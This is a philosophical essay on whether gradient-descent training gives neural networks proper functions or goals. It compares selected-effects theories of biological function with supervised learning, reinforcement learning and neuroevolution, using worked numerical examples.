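# Whether gradient-descent training gives a neural network functions and purposes

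## Functions, purposes and how a network is trained

A heart pumps blood, and most people would say that is what it is for. Philosophers call what a thing is for its "function", and for more than half a century they have argued about how things nobody designed, such as hearts, come to have functions. One family of answers, the selected-effects theories, explains functions by their history. On these theories, hearts are for pumping because earlier hearts that pumped helped their owners survive and leave offspring, which is why hearts still exist.

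Artificial neural networks are also shaped by their history. A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, using many adjustable numbers. Programmers usually start with random numbers and let an automatic procedure, gradient descent, correct them in many small steps until the outputs are good enough. Natural selection may have given the heart its function, and the question is whether training likewise gives a network or its parts functions, and perhaps even goals.

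A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is cold, and a trained network takes in a photograph and outputs the label "panda". Both respond to something in the world, and both can go wrong. A thermostat hung in a draught may overheat the house, and the network may label a brown bear as a panda. It is easy to explain why these are mistakes by referring to the people involved, who wanted a comfortable room or correctly sorted photographs. It is much harder to say whether anything about the device itself makes it for one thing rather than another, so that it has a purpose that doesn't depend on its owner's.

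### What a heart does and what it is for

A heart pumps blood, makes a thumping sound, gives off some heat and takes up room in the chest. Listing these effects doesn't identify pumping as the heart's function, so a theory of function has to add some way to distinguish it from the others.

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins 1975) ties a part's function to explanations of what the whole system can do. Scientists often explain how a complicated system does something by breaking the task down into simpler tasks done by its parts. A factory line can produce a finished product because each worker or machine on it can complete one task and the tasks come in the right order. A worker on the line can do many other things, but his function there is the task we mention when we explain how the line makes its product. In general, a part has the function of doing F in a system if it can do F there and a good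 explanation of something the whole system can do relies on that ability. Philosophers now call this causal-role function. The heart has the causal-role function of pumping because we appeal to pumping when we explain how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and wastes.

Cummins saw that one could contrive an analysis that gives the heart's thump a function. On this analysis, each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, the sounds add up to a general "circulatory noise", and the heart supplies the throb. He thought such an analysis would have almost no point. Breaking a capacity down is worthwhile when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind, so that the way the parts are organised explains most of the capacity. A noise made up of smaller noises barely meets these conditions. He accepted that this makes talk of functions a matter of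 degree.

Causal-role functions are easy to find in a neural network. If one group of units responds to dark patches around eyes, and later units use this response to tell pandas from other bears, then the group has a causal-role function in the network's ability to label pandas, whatever the group's history. But a thermostat's temperature sensor also has a causal-role function, and so does a cloud, even though clouds are not for anything. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, pointed out that clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, which keeps soil moist enough for plants.

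Clouds lack a proper function, Millikan's term for what a thing is supposed to do. A thing can have a proper function and be unable to perform it. A defective can opener that cannot open any can is still for opening cans, and a diseased heart that cannot pump is still for pumping. Cummins's definition does not allow this, because it requires that a part be capable of doing whatever its function is. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a heart with a hole in the wall between its chambers. If the heart cannot circulate enough blood, then on the causal-role view it lacks that function. Cummins does not regard this as a defect, because he does not think a theory of function has to explain malfunction. Millikan treats the two notions as answers to different questions. Cummins explains what it is for a thing to function *as*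 a pump, and she explains what it is for pumping to be *the* function of a thing.

A malfunction is a failure caused by a fault in the thing itself, so not every failure is a malfunction. A courtship display with nothing wrong with it may still fail to attract a mate because none is in sight. The distinction matters for networks because a network may give a bad answer either because its training left it defective or because someone has given it a kind of picture that its training didn't include.

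A theory of proper function should also separate functions from side effects, whether or not those side effects happen to be useful. Noses hold up spectacles, but nobody thinks that is their function. The causal-role view faces stronger objections on this point. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, object that neurons both transmit signals and produce heat, and that the causal-role view must count both as functions. This is a little too quick, because Cummins can reply, as he did about the thump, that no interesting explanation of what brains can do relies on the heat. But his reply depends on which ability someone wants to explain. The heat would be a function for someone studying how the head stays warm, and a proper function is not supposed to depend on the investigator's interests.

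In this debate, "supposed to" refers to a thing's function, not to morality or a cosmic plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that those who call functions "normative" usually mean only that a thing can fall short of its function. For example, a pineal gland (a small gland in the brain) can have the function of secreting the hormone melatonin even when it cannot secrete any. It does not follow that anyone ought to do anything about it. Whether training gives a network functions is therefore a question of fact. If training does confer proper functions, some of what a network does succeeds or fails by a standard that its own history sets. Otherwise, the only standards are those that people apply to it.

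### Why the thermostat is the usual contrast

The thermostat has long featured in this debate because, on one influential account, it has a purpose. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a founding essay of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) explained purposeful behaviour by negative feedback. A system with negative feedback measures how far it is from a target state and acts to shrink the gap. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, it turns the heater on until the room reaches 20, then turns it off. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

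A thermostat has no purpose of its own because its target comes from people. Somebody set the dial to 20, and a manufacturer wired the sensor to drive a heater. With the contacts swapped, the same parts could run a cooler. Which arrangement is right depends on what the manufacturer and the householder wanted, not on the parts. Cummins illustrates this kind of explanation with a gnomon, the upright piece that casts the shadow on a sundial. When we say that the gnomon is there because it casts a shadow, we are giving the reason of the person who put it there. He then imagines that the "sundial" is really a stone that fell onto an old mosaic when a building collapsed, and that local people have used it to tell the time for centuries. The stone may well have acquired a function through their use of it, but it is not there because it casts a shadow.

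Millikan objects more generally that feedback is only a sign of purpose, as litmus paper turning red is a sign of acidity. She considers the sign extremely reliable in practice, but doesn't think having a purpose consists in having feedback. On her view it consists, very roughly, in descending from earlier things that performed the effect and existing because those earlier things performed it.

A trained network is a more interesting case than a thermostat because feedback in training changes the network itself, while a thermostat's feedback changes only the room. If a group of units now responds to pandas, that may be because earlier versions of those units gave responses that helped produce the right label. This at least resembles the account of how hearts got their function. The contrast with the thermostat is not clean, since people also choose the training examples and decide what counts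 as an error. Whether the resemblance to hearts is close enough to give the network functions depends on the details of the training procedure.

### How training changes a network

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The weights therefore determine the network's output for any input. An image classifier typically outputs a list of probabilities, one for each category.

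Training the network requires a measure of how bad its outputs are, called the loss. The loss is a single number that is high when the network does badly on the training examples and low when it does well. A common loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. For a picture of a panda, the loss is about 2.3 if the network gives "panda" a probability of 0.1, and about 0.7 if it gives 0.5.

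Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing the weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is its slope: how fast the loss rises as that weight goes up. If the slope is positive, the weight should come down, and if it is negative, the weight should go up. The rule is

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

where the step size is a small number that the programmer picks.

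The smallest example is a network with one weight, w. The network multiplies its input by w, and its only training example has the input 1 and the correct output 3. If the loss is the squared error, it equals (w − 3)², and its gradient is 2(w − 3). If w starts at 1, the loss is 4 and the gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4, and the loss falls to 2.56. At the next step, the gradient is −3.2, the weight moves to 1.72 and the loss falls to about 1.64. With this step size, each step moves the weight a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. With a step size of 1, the weight would alternate between 1 and 5 forever, and the loss would stay at 4.

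Real networks can have millions of weights or far more, and the same rule changes all of them at once, each by a small amount based on its own slope. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates the slopes by working backwards through the network from the error at the output. No person or part of the program consults a description of what a particular unit should detect during this process.

In supervised learning, each training input comes with the correct output. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) uses the example of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts pictures into 1000 categories. The training program selects a picture, AlexNet assigns a probability to each category, the program supplies the correct label, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. Over many pictures, AlexNet becomes more likely to give the correct label the highest probability. Butlin points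 out that the feedback includes the right answer for the input the network has just received, and that the network's answer doesn't affect which picture comes next. Language models get their basic training in much the same way, with the next word of an existing text as the correct answer.

In reinforcement learning there is no answer sheet. The system observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is simply a number, and the action helps to determine the state it faces next. The aim of training is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much total reward as possible. Butlin's example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games with the game score as its reward. Nobody tells DQN which move was best. It sees only whether the score changed, and a move that scores nothing may be the one that makes a high score possible later. DQN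 copes by estimating, for each state s and action a, how much reward will follow in the long run. This estimate is Q(s, a). After each move, training shifts the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ is a factor, usually a little below 1, that discounts later reward. Say that a move earns nothing, that it leads to a position from which DQN expects 10 points, that γ is 0.9 and that the old estimate for the move was 4. The error is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, so the estimate goes up although the move itself did not score. In this way credit travels back along the chain of moves that led to the points.

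### Functions of parts and goals of wholes

Even if training gives a network functions, it does not follow that the network has goals. A heart has a function, which it can perform well or badly, but it does not pursue anything. Butlin treats functions and goals as two different ways of being subject to a standard. A function can belong to a part of a system, and the part is judged by whether it produces the effect it is for. A goal belongs to a whole system, whose actions succeed or fail according to whether they help to bring the goal about. He thinks that AlexNet has the function of classifying images but has no goals, while DQN, a reinforcement learning system, has goals because its training takes account of what its actions lead to. One can accept this distinction without agreeing with him about either system.

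The two claims therefore need separate arguments. To show that a pattern of activity in AlexNet has the function of indicating pandas, one would look at how training produced that pattern and connected it to the label. This would not show whether AlexNet is trying to achieve anything. One also cannot infer functions in the parts from behaviour that looks goal-directed, because the thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, yet its parts get their functions from its makers.

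Philosophers disagree about whether functions or goals come first. Dong and Piccinini define a biological function as a regular contribution to the goals of organisms, by which they mean survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Goals come first on this account, but they need not belong to the thing that has the function, because Dong and Piccinini also mean the account to cover the tools and artifacts that organisms make. Part of a network could then presumably have a function, as a thermostat does, because it serves the people who built or use the network, even if the network has no goals of its own. A theory that bases functions on history can instead explain goals in terms of functions. It can also allow that a network's parts have functions while the network as a whole pursues no goal.

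## How a history of selection gives a thing a function

Most histories do not give a thing a function. A boulder may sit in a valley because a glacier left it there, but it is not there for any purpose. Philosophers who explain functions by history therefore have to say what kind of history is enough. They have argued about this since the 1970s, and much of the argument has consisted of one philosopher proposing a definition and another finding something that meets it but clearly has no function.

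### Wright's definition and the leaking hose

The definition that started the debate comes from Wright (1976), in *Functions*, a reprint of a paper he published in 1973. Wright began with the fact that saying what a thing is for often explains why it is there. We have hearts because they pump blood, and we do not have them because they thump. On his analysis, the function of X is Z if and only if both of these are true:

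- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

The clause about consequences excludes anything that explains why a thing is present but does not result from its presence. Oxygen is in the blood because it combines with haemoglobin, the protein that carries it, but nobody would say that this is what the oxygen is for. Oxygen gets into the blood by combining with haemoglobin, so the combining is not a consequence of its being there. Supplying energy is such a consequence, and it also helps to explain why blood carries oxygen.

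Wright wanted one formula for the functions of both artifacts, such as can openers, and organs, such as kidneys, and he wanted it to be one that creationists and Darwinians could both accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why the "does" in his formula covers the past, the present and the future. A heart is there because hearts pumped in the past, while a new can opener may be in the drawer because it will open cans.

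In 1976 Christopher Boorse described an accident that satisfies both clauses of Wright's definition. A scientist connects a laser to a supply of chlorine gas with a rubber hose, and the hose springs a leak. He notices it, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise he would have mended it, and the release of gas is a consequence of the leak. By Wright's definition, then, the leak has the function of releasing gas, which cannot be right, because the leak is not for anything.

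Wright later conceded a similar case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a man grips a pole, the grip lets an electric current run through him, and the current prevents him from letting go. In 2010 Wright added that the consequence must be a "virtue", which for natural selection means that it is adaptive. This excludes the pole case and presumably the leak, but only if we can already say what makes a consequence a virtue. That is fairly easy for a kidney and much harder for something that neither lives nor reproduces. Wright's account also seems to share Cummins's difficulty with malfunction, because a heart that cannot pump does not meet the second clause.

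In *Functions*, written after Wright's paper, Godfrey-Smith uses a simpler case adapted from Boorse. A small rock in a stream holds up a larger one. If it did not, the water would carry the small rock away, so it is there because it holds up the larger one. The rock, the leak and the man's grip all persist because of something they do, but none of them descends from earlier things that did the same. Most selected-effects theorists responded by requiring a line of descent.

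### Millikan's families of copies

Millikan's theory is the best-known version of this repair. On her account, an item has the *direct* proper function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier items, or a copy of a copy, and exists partly because those earlier items did F. She uses "copy" fairly loosely. The later item must have some of its features because the earlier item had them, so that a difference in the earlier one would have made a difference in the later one. Photocopies and genes meet this condition. One heart does not directly produce another, but Millikan counts hearts as a family too, because copied genes build them in much the same way in each generation. Boorse's leak has no direct proper function, because it does not belong to a family of leaks whose earlier members survived by gassing scientists.

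Members of a family often fail to perform their function. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but that is still their function, because sperm exist today as a result of the few that did. Millikan calls the circumstances in which past members performed their function "Normal conditions", capitalised to distinguish them from usual conditions. For sperm, these conditions include having an egg within reach. Few sperm ever do, so most fail without malfunctioning.

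The requirement of copying creates a difficulty, because animals constantly produce behaviour and brain states that none of their ancestors had. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, defends Millikan's answer, beginning with her example of a chameleon's skin. (He assumes for the example that the colour changes are for camouflage, though they may also be social signals.) The mechanism in the skin has a relational function, which is to produce whatever colour matches the background rather than any particular colour. If a chameleon sits on a surface whose colour no chameleon has ever had, the mechanism is supposed to produce that new colour. The new colour is not a copy of anything, so it has no direct proper function. It does have the *derived* proper function of hiding the animal, because that is what the mechanism is supposed to achieve by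 producing it.

A product's derived functions are the effects that its producer is supposed to bring about by making it. For example, a honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance whose form depends on where the nectar is. The mechanism behind the dance is supposed to make the dance match the location, so that other bees go there and bring back nectar. If a bee dances for a spot to the southeast that no bee has danced for before, that dance still has the derived functions of sending bees southeast and bringing in nectar. The bee's other functions do not pass to the dance, because the bee does not perform them by dancing.

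A chain of this kind has to begin with something that already has a function. Roloff accepts that a mechanism with no proper function cannot pass one on to its products. In Millikan's view, a chain can also begin with human purposes, which is why a newly invented tool can have a function before anyone has copied it.

Karen Neander's version is limited to biology. Under her 1991 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, the function of a part is whatever parts of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in passing on genes, including through relatives) and caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the part. Hearts and kidneys easily meet this definition, but a habit that one rat learned last week does not, because it did not cause any genotype to spread. Neander offered the definition as an account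 of functions in physiology, so it does not rule out that learning can confer functions of another kind.

Some traits persist after they stop doing what they were selected for. Wings spread among the emu's ancestors because they helped those ancestors fly, but nobody thinks a modern emu's wings are broken because it can't fly. Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths therefore hold that a trait's current function depends only on recent selection. Selection can still maintain a trait that every member of a species has by removing harmful mutations.

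### Why a thing exists and how it can fail

Selected-effects theorists defend their view mainly by pointing to what it explains. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, uses the example of zebra stripes. Biologists who say that stripes have the function of deterring biting flies mean to explain why zebras have stripes. A zebra must have stripes before they can deter flies, so the explanation refers to the effects of past stripes, which are one of the causes of present ones. Past stripes deterred flies, striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones, and the offspring inherited the stripes.

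Garson doubts that selection explains why one particular zebra has stripes, which seems to depend on the genes it inherited and how it developed. Some philosophers disagree, at least for populations with a lot of competition. Garson thinks the dispute makes little difference to functions, because a biologist who says stripes have a function is talking about zebras in general. A trait also doesn't need to be common to have a function. About one in a hundred male ruffs, a kind of wading bird, looks like a female, and the unusual features of these males still have functions.

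A heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on its history of selection rather than its present condition. Garson compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock. A rock is igneous because of how it formed, even if it is now cold and worn. A heart's function also doesn't depend on what anyone wants from it. If it did, selected-effects theorists' use of functions to explain what thoughts are about would be circular, since wanting something is already a mental state about something.

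### Synapses and habits

None of these explanations seems to depend on copying in particular. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) builds on this observation to argue that anyone who accepts the traditional theory ought to accept a broader one. On the broader theory, a trait has the function of doing F if doing F caused it to reproduce more successfully or to last longer than alternatives within a population. Philosophers call the second possibility differential persistence, or differential retention.

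Trial-and-error learning shows why Garson wants the change. An animal in a cage tries running, jumping and pulling a lever, and only the lever brings a food pellet. The animal comes to pull the lever more often. We can explain this by saying that pulling the lever brings food, an explanation of the same form as the one about stripes. Millikan agrees that such behaviour acquires a function, but she thinks this is because each pull is a copy of earlier pulls. Garson finds it more natural to say that the animal had several dispositions and kept one at the expense of the others. If so, nothing has copied itself, but we can still explain why the animal pulls the lever, which is what we wanted from a theory of function.

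Synapses, the junctions through which one neuron passes signals to another, are his main example. They do not reproduce, but they can drive each other out. In experiments from the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye. Most neurons in the relevant part of a normal cat's visual cortex respond to both eyes. In these kittens, over the next few months, most came to respond only to the eye that could see, and they did not recover when the other eye was uncovered. The activity of the synapses from the working eye must have helped to eliminate the others, because disuse alone did not have this effect. When the experimenters deprived kittens of sight in both eyes, the neurons went on responding to both.

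On Garson's theory, the synapse that wins such a contest acquires the function of doing whatever caused it to win, which here is carrying visual information. The competition is even clearer in muscles. At birth, several motor neurons connect to each of a rat's muscle fibres, but two weeks later only one does. Because only one synapse can remain, it can succeed only if all the others fail.

Garson thinks that some useful changes in the brain confer no function. Under Hebb's rule, when one neuron often activates another, both change so that they are more likely to be active together. When this happens without competition between connections, he says, it creates no new function and at most amplifies an existing one.

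Millikan has another way to give the winning synapse a function. Natural selection presumably favoured brains that adapt to their surroundings by selecting among synapses, so the selected synapse has a derived function, like the chameleon's new colour. Garson admits that this works but objects that it is a roundabout way of undoing a restriction that nobody has justified. Roloff replies that Millikan adds nothing special to undo it. The chameleon's mechanism has a relational function, which is an ordinary direct function, and derived functions follow once we describe what such a mechanism produces.

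Even if Roloff is right about this, when the process that selects the winner has no function of its own, the winner would have a function on Garson's theory but not on Millikan's. The two theories may also assign the winner different functions. Garson allows the brain's reward system to have the evolved function of pursuing things like food and sex and, after drug use, a newer function of pursuing cocaine instead. Harriet Fagerberg regards such conflicts as an objection to his theory. Garson accepts them and points out that the traditional theory has them too, since selection among groups can favour the opposite of what selection among individuals favours.

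### The trouble with rocks

Dropping the requirement of copying brings back the silly cases. Harder rocks on a beach outlast softer ones because waves wear them away more slowly, so hardness would seem to have the function of resisting erosion. Garson wants to avoid this result because he thinks a definition of function should roughly fit what biologists attribute functions to, and they don't treat a rock that crumbles as one that has malfunctioned.

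His original answer was that selection takes place only within a population, whose members affect each other's chances. Rocks on an open beach are a mere collection, because how fast one erodes makes no difference to the next. Neander then suggested piling them up. Rocks in a pile do affect each other's chances, because the waves rub them together and the harder ones help to grind down the softer ones.

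Garson responds with a measure of how closely connected a group is, taken from John Matthewson. It is the number of pairs of members that affect each other, divided by the number of possible pairs. Ten rocks stacked in rows of four, three, two and one have 18 of 45 possible pairs in contact, a score of 0.4. Synapses competing for one muscle fibre score close to 1, because each affects all the others. If a group must score well above 0.5 to count as a population, the pile does not qualify, though Garson admits that any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The measure also depends on choosing the right group. By a rough estimate, the neurons of one region of the hippocampus score only about 0.08, far below the rocks. Garson replies that the relevant population is the handful of synapses competing for the same target, not the whole region.

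Garson's critics gave examples of better-connected rocks. Peter Schulte imagined a rockfall in which the rocks keep hitting each other on the way down the mountain, and Brandon Conley suggested leaving rocks in a tumbler for a long time. Every rock may eventually hit every other. Garson now concedes that connectedness alone does not exclude such rocks.

Conley concludes that Garson should never have dropped the requirement of copying. But that requirement does not exclude every silly case. Mark Bedau argued that clay crystals can undergo a form of natural selection, and Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that duplicates ball bearings when they fall into certain gaps. Smooth bearings fall in more often than rough ones, so they are copied more often and come to outnumber them, yet few people would say that this gives their smoothness a function.

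Schulte proposes that members of a population must compete, in the sense that one harms another's chances by doing what improves its own. If two hungry mice run for the same food pellet, the faster mouse feeds itself by depriving the slower one. Rocks do not compete in this sense, because a hard rock gains nothing by grinding down a soft one and even wears itself away a little. Garson thinks this is nearly right but too broad. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it harms the others while helping itself, but he would not call that competition, because competitors need something to compete for. He also sees no reason to leave out cooperation, since animals that help each other reach the water affect each other's chances too.

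His 2024 definition therefore describes a population as a collection of individuals of the same type that use a common resource. Each individual's use of the resource affects the others' ability to use it, and so affects their chances of lasting, surviving or reproducing. Tumbling rocks use no resource, so they are not a population and their hardness has no function. Synapses that compete for one muscle fibre still count as a population.

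The definition excludes the ball bearings less clearly. If the machine has only a few gaps, a bearing that occupies one keeps another out, and the gaps look very much like a common resource. The definition may also exclude too much. Richard Lewontin described two strains of bacteria that multiply at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other, and he regarded this as natural selection. On Garson's definition the two strains are not a population, so whatever makes one multiply faster does not gain a function from that strain's success.

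Pierrick Bourrat objects that biologists define "population" in several ways and that Garson has simply picked one. He also asks why we should not let rocks have functions and then ignore those functions. Garson answers that functions are supposed to be facts about the world, and that whether individuals affect each other is such a fact, while "the wolves of Idaho" is a group that someone has marked off on a map. This is a good reason to require real interaction, but it does not justify preferring shared resources to collisions, which are just as real. The case for that preference still rests largely on its implying that rocks have no functions.

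### Whether learning is selection at all

Justine Kingsbury holds that selection requires copying. Her test, adapted with small changes from work by David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn, requires repeated cycles in which items vary, interact with their environment and make copies, with the interactions causing some items to leave more copies than others. The erosion of rocks on a beach is only sorting, because each rock goes through it once and leaves no descendants. Garson cites Kingsbury for the rock example and for criticism of the appeal to trial-and-error learning.

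Operant conditioning, in which reward makes an animal repeat what it did, may count as the kind of selection that gives a thing a function. A pigeon in a box scratches the floor and pecks at various things, including a button that releases food. Over time it pecks the button more and does other things less. The objection that these pecks come from some lasting state of the pigeon, rather than from earlier pecks, is not decisive. A mother's heart does not directly cause her child's heart either, and hearts are supposed to be the clearest case of descent.

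Other kinds of learning fit the model of selection less well. Suppose a gardener tries out ideas about growing tomatoes over several years. She begins with untreated soil, makes it more acid with some success, and then adds nutrients too, which works. The ideas resemble a lineage, each a modified version of the last, but the winning idea survives without leaving descendants, because she stops modifying it and starts believing it. Someone who reads in a book that Paris is the capital of France may not have considered any rival idea, in which case there is nothing to select from. If infants begin with many rough ways of grouping things and lose most of them, that is also sorting without reproduction, unless something in the process makes copies.

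On Millikan's theory, the gardener's belief and the reader's could still have derived functions. But the fact that a belief came from learning doesn't show that it came from selection and so has a function of its own.

Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), explains how learning can give a system functions without claiming that learning is a form of selection. He asks why a system reliably produces a certain outcome across different inputs and circumstances. Sometimes the reason is that producing the outcome in the past helped to stabilise the behaviour that leads to it. This can happen through natural selection or through learning from feedback, and either can make the outcome a function of the system. Shea's account avoids the disputes about copies and populations, but much then depends on what counts as learning from feedback. The feedback must change what the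 system is disposed to do, which a thermostat's feedback does not, and the change must happen because of how the system's earlier outputs turned out.

### The conditions compared

The table lists what each theory requires, so that readers can check whether gradient descent meets those requirements. "Feedback" here means that the effects of earlier items, or of the thing's own earlier activity, help explain why the thing exists, remains or behaves as it does.

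| Theory | Feedback | Variation | Some variants last or spread better | Copying | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright's 1973 analysis | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Millikan, direct functions | Required | Required | Required | Required | No separate condition |
| Millikan, derived functions | Only in the history of the producer | Same | Same | Same | Same |
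| Neander, functions in physiology | Required | Required | Required | Required, through genes | Implied by natural selection |
| Garson's 2024 definition | Required | Required | Required | Not required | Required, with a shared resource |
| Kingsbury's test | Required, through the environment | Required | Required | Required, in repeated cycles | No separate condition |
| Shea, learning from feedback | Required, and it must change dispositions | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

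## Whether gradient descent is a kind of selection

In a round of natural selection, individuals differ from each other and some leave more offspring than others, so the next generation has more of whatever made those individuals successful. A step of gradient descent starts with one network, calculates how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts all the weights at once. Nothing in this description competes or leaves offspring, so on the stricter theories of function, training would seem not to give a network functions. However, a short piece of mathematics connects the two procedures, and much of the disagreement is about how much it proves.

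### One step and one generation

Suppose we make many variants of a network with one weight, w, by adding random noise. Each variant has the weight w + s × e, where e is a random number from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a spread of 1, and s is a small number that sets the size of the changes. We run every variant and write down its loss. Then

gradient of the average loss = average of (loss × e) / s

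The average loss on the left covers the whole cloud of variants around w. If we shift w up slightly, the cloud moves with it, so variants above w become more common and variants below it become rarer. For a bell curve, each variant's frequency changes by a proportion e/s per unit of shift. Multiplying each variant's loss by this change and averaging gives the right-hand side. If s is small, the average loss is almost the same as the loss at w, and the formula gives the slope that gradient descent uses. The formula also works for millions of weights, each with its own noise, because the effects of the noise in the other weights average out.

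The one-weight network with the loss (w − 3)² shows this with easy numbers. Let w be 1 and s be 0.1, and let e take only the values +1 and −1. The variants are 1.1 and 0.9, and their losses are 3.61 and 4.41. The average of loss × e is (3.61 − 4.41)/2 = −0.4, and dividing by 0.1 gives −4. The gradient rule, 2(w − 3), also gives −4. (With a more complicated loss, two variants would give only an approximation.)

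Now suppose that these variants reproduce. Half the population has the weight 1.1 and half has 0.9, and the half with 1.1, which does better, produces 70 per cent of the next generation. The average weight rises from 1 to 0.7 × 1.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.04. A step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 also takes the weight from 1 to 1.04. Stronger selection would correspond to a larger step.

Evolutionary biologists have a general formula for such changes, the Price equation. When offspring inherit a trait unchanged, the change in its average equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. This covariance is the slope of relative fitness against the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance. In the example, the two variants have relative fitnesses of 1.4 and 0.6, so the slope is 0.8/0.2 = 4, the variance is 0.01, and the change is 0.04. In *The Price equation reveals a universal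 force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) uses the equation to put natural selection and gradient descent into one framework. As a population narrows around its average, the slope across individuals becomes the gradient at a single point. The equation then describes how one network changes, rather than a population.

This is less evidence than it might seem. The framework also covers Newton's method, which finds the minimum of a function from its slope and curvature, and few people would say that the number it finds is there because of selection. Frank describes his law as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis. He also points out that in nature the slope is multiplied by the variation a population happens to have, whereas in an algorithm it is multiplied by whatever the programmer chose. In nature, then, a population whose members all have equally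 long legs cannot evolve longer ones until some variation appears.

### Networks that really do compete

Programmers can also train networks by making variants and testing them. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed the simplest version. A program adds a small random number to every weight and checks how the loss changes. It always keeps the new weights if the loss falls. If the loss rises, it keeps them with a probability that decreases with the size of the rise. They proved that when the mutations are very small, the network follows gradient descent plus random noise, and that averaging over many separate runs removes the noise. They did not claim this for every evolutionary method, and schemes in which populations exchange information or networks change their wiring do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

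Six years later, *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) extended the result to a procedure with offspring. A parent network produces several mutated copies, and the best copy replaces it unless the parent does better than all of them. On average, the weights again move down the gradient, but the step length depends on the size of the mutations, not the steepness of the slope. Whitelam tested this on a network with 241 weights that had to reproduce a sine curve at ten points. The average loss over 480 runs closely followed the prediction until the slope became too shallow for mutations of that size.

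A winning offspring also keeps its whole mutation, although to a first approximation only the part along the slope affects the loss. Gradient descent moves only along the slope, so a weight whose slope is zero does not change. Whitelam estimates that the random movement in other directions slows the evolutionary method by a factor that depends on how many directions of the loss are strongly curved. In large networks most directions seem to be nearly flat, which may be why the evolutionary method works with so many weights.

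Evolution strategies are a family of methods that score many randomly altered copies of a network and use the scores to update it. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports the first successful use of them to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. Developers usually use reinforcement learning for this. Here the altered copies actually exist, and each one produces answers that are scored. But in the versions that weight each random change by its score, the new network blends all the copies, and none of them survives as the next parent. These versions apply the formula above, and Whitelam notes that their purpose is to estimate the gradient of the averaged loss.

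### Losers that never exist

Ordinary gradient descent doesn't create the variants 1.1 and 0.9. The program runs the network once, with w at 1, and calculates the slope of −4 from the output and the error. The slope indicates how slightly different networks would have scored, but those networks never run. This is a difficulty for a selected-effects theory, because what a nonexistent network would have done is not part of anything's history.

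Gradient descent also doesn't check whether a change lowers the loss before keeping it. With a step size of 1.1, it would move the weight from 1 to 5.4 and raise the loss from 4 to 5.76. Whitelam's procedure would reject an offspring with a higher loss and keep the parent, but gradient descent keeps the new weight and calculates another slope. With a sensible step size the loss usually falls, but gradient descent never keeps a weight because its loss was lower than another's.

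Still, much of the history is real. The network with w at 1 did exist, its output was 1 when it should have been 3, and the size of that error determined the step. In a larger network, the slope for a connection is the sending unit's activity multiplied by a measure of the error at the receiving unit. If a unit is inactive when the network is shown a picture of a panda, that picture doesn't change the unit's outgoing connections. If the unit is active and a stronger signal from it would have made "panda" more probable, the connection changes to strengthen that signal. The change therefore depends both on what the unit did and on what a slightly different connection would have achieved, but training doesn't run rival networks and compare them.

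One can argue that rivals matter in biology only because natural selection can't favor one variant over another unless both exist. If every zebra had stripes, there would be no stripeless zebras whose fate could affect the next generation. Gradient descent, however, can calculate how a small change to a network's weights would affect its error without running the changed network. On this view, requiring actual rivals confuses the usual means of selection with what makes selection relevant to functions, which is that a thing's effects help explain why it is there.

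The trouble with this argument is that designers also calculate what would happen. An engineer may work out on paper that a thin beam would break and then build a thick one. The thin beam never exists, and we say the thick one is for holding up the roof because the engineer meant it to. If hypothetical failures are enough for selection, gradient descent begins to look like an automated version of the engineer's calculation. But the engineer knows what a roof is, while the program that computes the slopes has only a number to reduce and a rule for reducing it. The program therefore has no intention of its own to pass on to the parts it changes, so any functions they have must come from their history or from the people who set up the training.

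### Whether the variation is too well directed

Mutations are random in the sense that they don't tend to be the ones an organism needs. Darwin's theory was impressive partly because it explained good design without assuming that useful changes come up more often than useless ones. In gradient descent, by contrast, every change is in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, at least on the examples used at that step. It seems as if the changes are already useful when they occur, so that selection has no role.

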